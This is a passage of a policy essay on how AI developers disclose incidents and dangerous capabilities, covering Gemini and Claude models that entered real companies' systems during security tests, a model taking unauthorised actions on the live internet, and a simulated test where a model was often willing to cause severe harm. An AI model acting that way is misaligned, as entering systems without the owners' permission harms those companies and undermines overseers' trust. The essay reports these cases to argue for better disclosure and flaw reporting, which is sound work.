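Google disclosed Gemini's break-ins at three companies only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had not thought the break-ins required public disclosure. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), Google reasoned that the episode was not misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. Gemini had mistakenly treated real companies as part of the test and stopped each time it detected the error. Heather Adkins, who runs security engineering at Google, said the model had "acted appropriately".

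It is less certain when Google found out. 凤凰网's *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Journal*'s report, says that Irregular told the company in May. But an Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the firm had notified the companies in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) gives the same date for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The later date fits better with Anthropic's account, in which neither it nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection until July. Google waited about seven weeks to tell the public if it found out in late July, or about four months if it found out in May.

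Google's comparison of Gemini to the ethical hackers who help companies find security flaws is weak, because companies normally invite those hackers. Anthropic also had a model that stopped when it realised its target was real, and it published that case with the others. Google had similar facts but made the opposite decision, largely because it asked whether its model had misbehaved, while a website's owner wants to know whether someone got in.

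OpenAI has since argued for a lower threshold for reporting. Kai Chen, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, told the *Journal* that a finding can be worth sharing even if it caused no harm and fits no wider pattern, according to 凤凰网. In September the company published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic has also promised a regular process, with clear criteria for what it will report and when. For break-ins, the simplest criterion would be whether a model entered a system without the owner's permission, since that leaves a company little room to argue that it need not report an incident.

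All of these cases are incidents, so they mainly show how promptly companies report, and they are poor evidence of whether a company would admit that a model could do something dangerous. A break-in leaves traces on someone else's computers, and in these cases one outside firm knew about the problem at several competitors. A capability evaluation inside a company may leave no trace that outsiders can find. In that case, exposure is much less likely and depends mostly on staff willing to speak.

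Hacking skill also has more commercial value than knowledge of weapons. People who need to find security flaws will pay for a model that is good at it, but hardly anyone will pay more for a model because it knows about nerve agents. Developers will therefore probably be more open about their models' hacking skill than about their knowledge of weapons. Amazon did publish the finding that one of its models gave material help with planning a radiological attack, but only after reducing the danger.

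### Whether the warnings are advertising

Some people are suspicious of any warning about a hacking model because such a model is commercially valuable. Chirag Mehta, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, mocked the July report by imagining Anthropic boasting: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." Another analyst there pointed out that the break-ins happened only because the companies had told their models to hack something.

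Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. In her view, the company has concentrated on possible catastrophes and neglected the harm its chatbot can do now, such as through ordinary errors. On this account, an accurate warning can still mislead by drawing attention to distant dangers that make the product look powerful.

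Critics could find some support in the July report, which ended by listing ways in which Anthropic's incidents differed from OpenAI's, most of them favourable to Anthropic. The company had found the break-ins itself, its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, the set-up was more at fault than the models, and its newest model had stopped when it recognised a real target. The September report withdrew the claim about the set-up and weakened the one about the newest model. When researchers reran that model from various stages of its attack, it usually carried on, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

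Anthropic's September report includes figures that few companies would choose to publish as marketing. The company wrote that in a simulated version of the malicious-package case, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. The figure was about 30% for two newer models, a drop that could make them look good.

Some of a company's actions are better evidence of its sincerity than its tone is. A sincere warning tends to require the company to give something up, reaches the people who can act on it no later than the press, and includes enough detail for an outsider to prove it wrong. The company also corrects it if it turns out to be exaggerated. The Mythos Preview announcement did fairly well by these standards, because Anthropic gave up general sales of the model for a time and anyone can inspect Mozilla's repairs. The December statement on cryptography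 did worse, because outsiders cannot check the companies' claims. But both companies moved up the replacement of their own encryption by several years, an expense that would be wasted if the danger were imaginary.

Outside checks have mostly confirmed the capabilities but found some of the claims about them too strong. Experts at firms paid by Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's findings and confirmed most of the flaws, but thought many were less serious than the model had rated them. VulnCheck independently found that some of the flaws were no longer new. The UK's AI Security Institute, which sells no models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute's report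 doesn't answer the analyst's objection about prompting, but it makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the problem to attract attention.

A developer's motive for reporting a flaw matters less to defenders than whether the report is accurate. A hospital has to patch a real flaw whether or not the company that found it hoped for publicity. But if a developer exaggerates, people who replace equipment for nothing will be slower to act on the next warning.

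### Warning a competitor

A developer that finds a dangerous capability has one audience with an immediate use for the news, the other companies that are training similar models. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement among its members to share three kinds of information:

- flaws in AI models that someone could exploit, including ways around their safeguards;
- threats to the models, such as attempts to steal or tamper with them;
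- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale.

The third kind amounts to a capability report between competitors, and companies have the most reason to hold it back. A company loses little by warning another about a method that defeats the safeguards of both, but it gives away a commercial secret if it reveals that its unreleased model can do something new. A rival who knows that something is possible will also look harder for it, as in Gidney's point about quantum circuits. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often members have shared a capability. Companies outside the forum get no warning, and one of them may be about to publish the weights of a similar model.

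In July 2026 the warning about the faulty tests seems to have taken a simpler route, from Anthropic to Irregular and from Irregular to the other companies. Anthropic also publicly urged its competitors to check their own records. A supplier that works for several developers can pass on a warning without the developers having to talk to one another. But it also has commercial reasons to keep quiet, since the developers pay it and the fault may be its own.

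Conversations between competitors can raise antitrust concerns. American law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and an agreement to delay a product can look like one. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

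Altman's view seems right for most warnings. If one company tells another that its model can design a dangerous virus and suggests a test, neither has promised to sell less or charge more. The legal risk is much greater if they then agree that both will hold their models back until spring. The lawsuit concerns talk of a slowdown, not the exchange of test results, so it is weak evidence that a warning alone would be illegal. But a cautious lawyer may not want to argue that distinction in court, and could advise engineers to say nothing.

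Congress dealt with a similar worry in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats, but not about biology. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on AI. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance with worked examples would probably be enough to let companies share warnings. Amodei's waiver would matter more if companies wanted to agree on what to do next.

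### Reports from outside the company

People outside a company can report what it has missed or would prefer to keep quiet. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a gap in its security, according to The Next Web. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained access to models that were not part of their work, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Nobody took the model's weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. It later described the incident in a risk report.

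That person found someone to tell, but Shayne Longpre and a large group of other specialists in AI, software security and law argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that many others don't. They thought reporting for general-purpose AI lagged far behind the established practice for software flaws, and proposed three changes.

The first is a standard form for flaw reports, with rules on how researchers should behave while testing. The form lets a company sort reports quickly and compare those that describe the same problem. The second is for developers to run disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws. Many existing programmes reward only conventional security bugs, and a chatbot that gives dangerous advice may not have one. The third is shared infrastructure for sending each report to everyone it concerns. A method that defeats one company's safeguards often works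 on another's, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed.

The second proposal includes a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take action against researchers who follow the rules. Most developers' terms of use forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but outside researchers have to try this to test them. Without a safe harbour, the company could close a researcher's account, which ends the project, or threaten a claim under the main US law against hacking. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research under that law. But the policy was meant for research into security flaws, so someone who tests whether a chatbot will help to make a poison may not be covered.

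A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies whose models have the same weakness. A safe harbour also has to be narrow enough that a criminal can't claim to have been doing research. Safe harbours therefore usually protect only people who report privately and promptly, take no more data than they need to prove the flaw, and don't share dangerous output with anyone else.

Some companies pay people to find flaws in their safeguards but limit what they can disclose. In 2025, OpenAI offered rewards for ways around its biological safeguards and required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. Keeping the methods secret makes sense because others could copy them, but there is less reason to conceal that a safeguard failed, since customers and officials who rely on it need to know.

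The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that reports of failed safeguards badly need an established route. The Federation of American Scientists' reporting hub and Hersman's fusion centre would both receive such reports, though Hersman's centre would suit a company with security-cleared staff better than a graduate student.

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure would work for the student with small changes. The coordinator would also warn other developers whose models might fail in the same way, and the method could stay private while it still worked. But the student should be free to say after an agreed date that the safeguard had failed. Otherwise, a company could offer legal protection in exchange for the student's silence.
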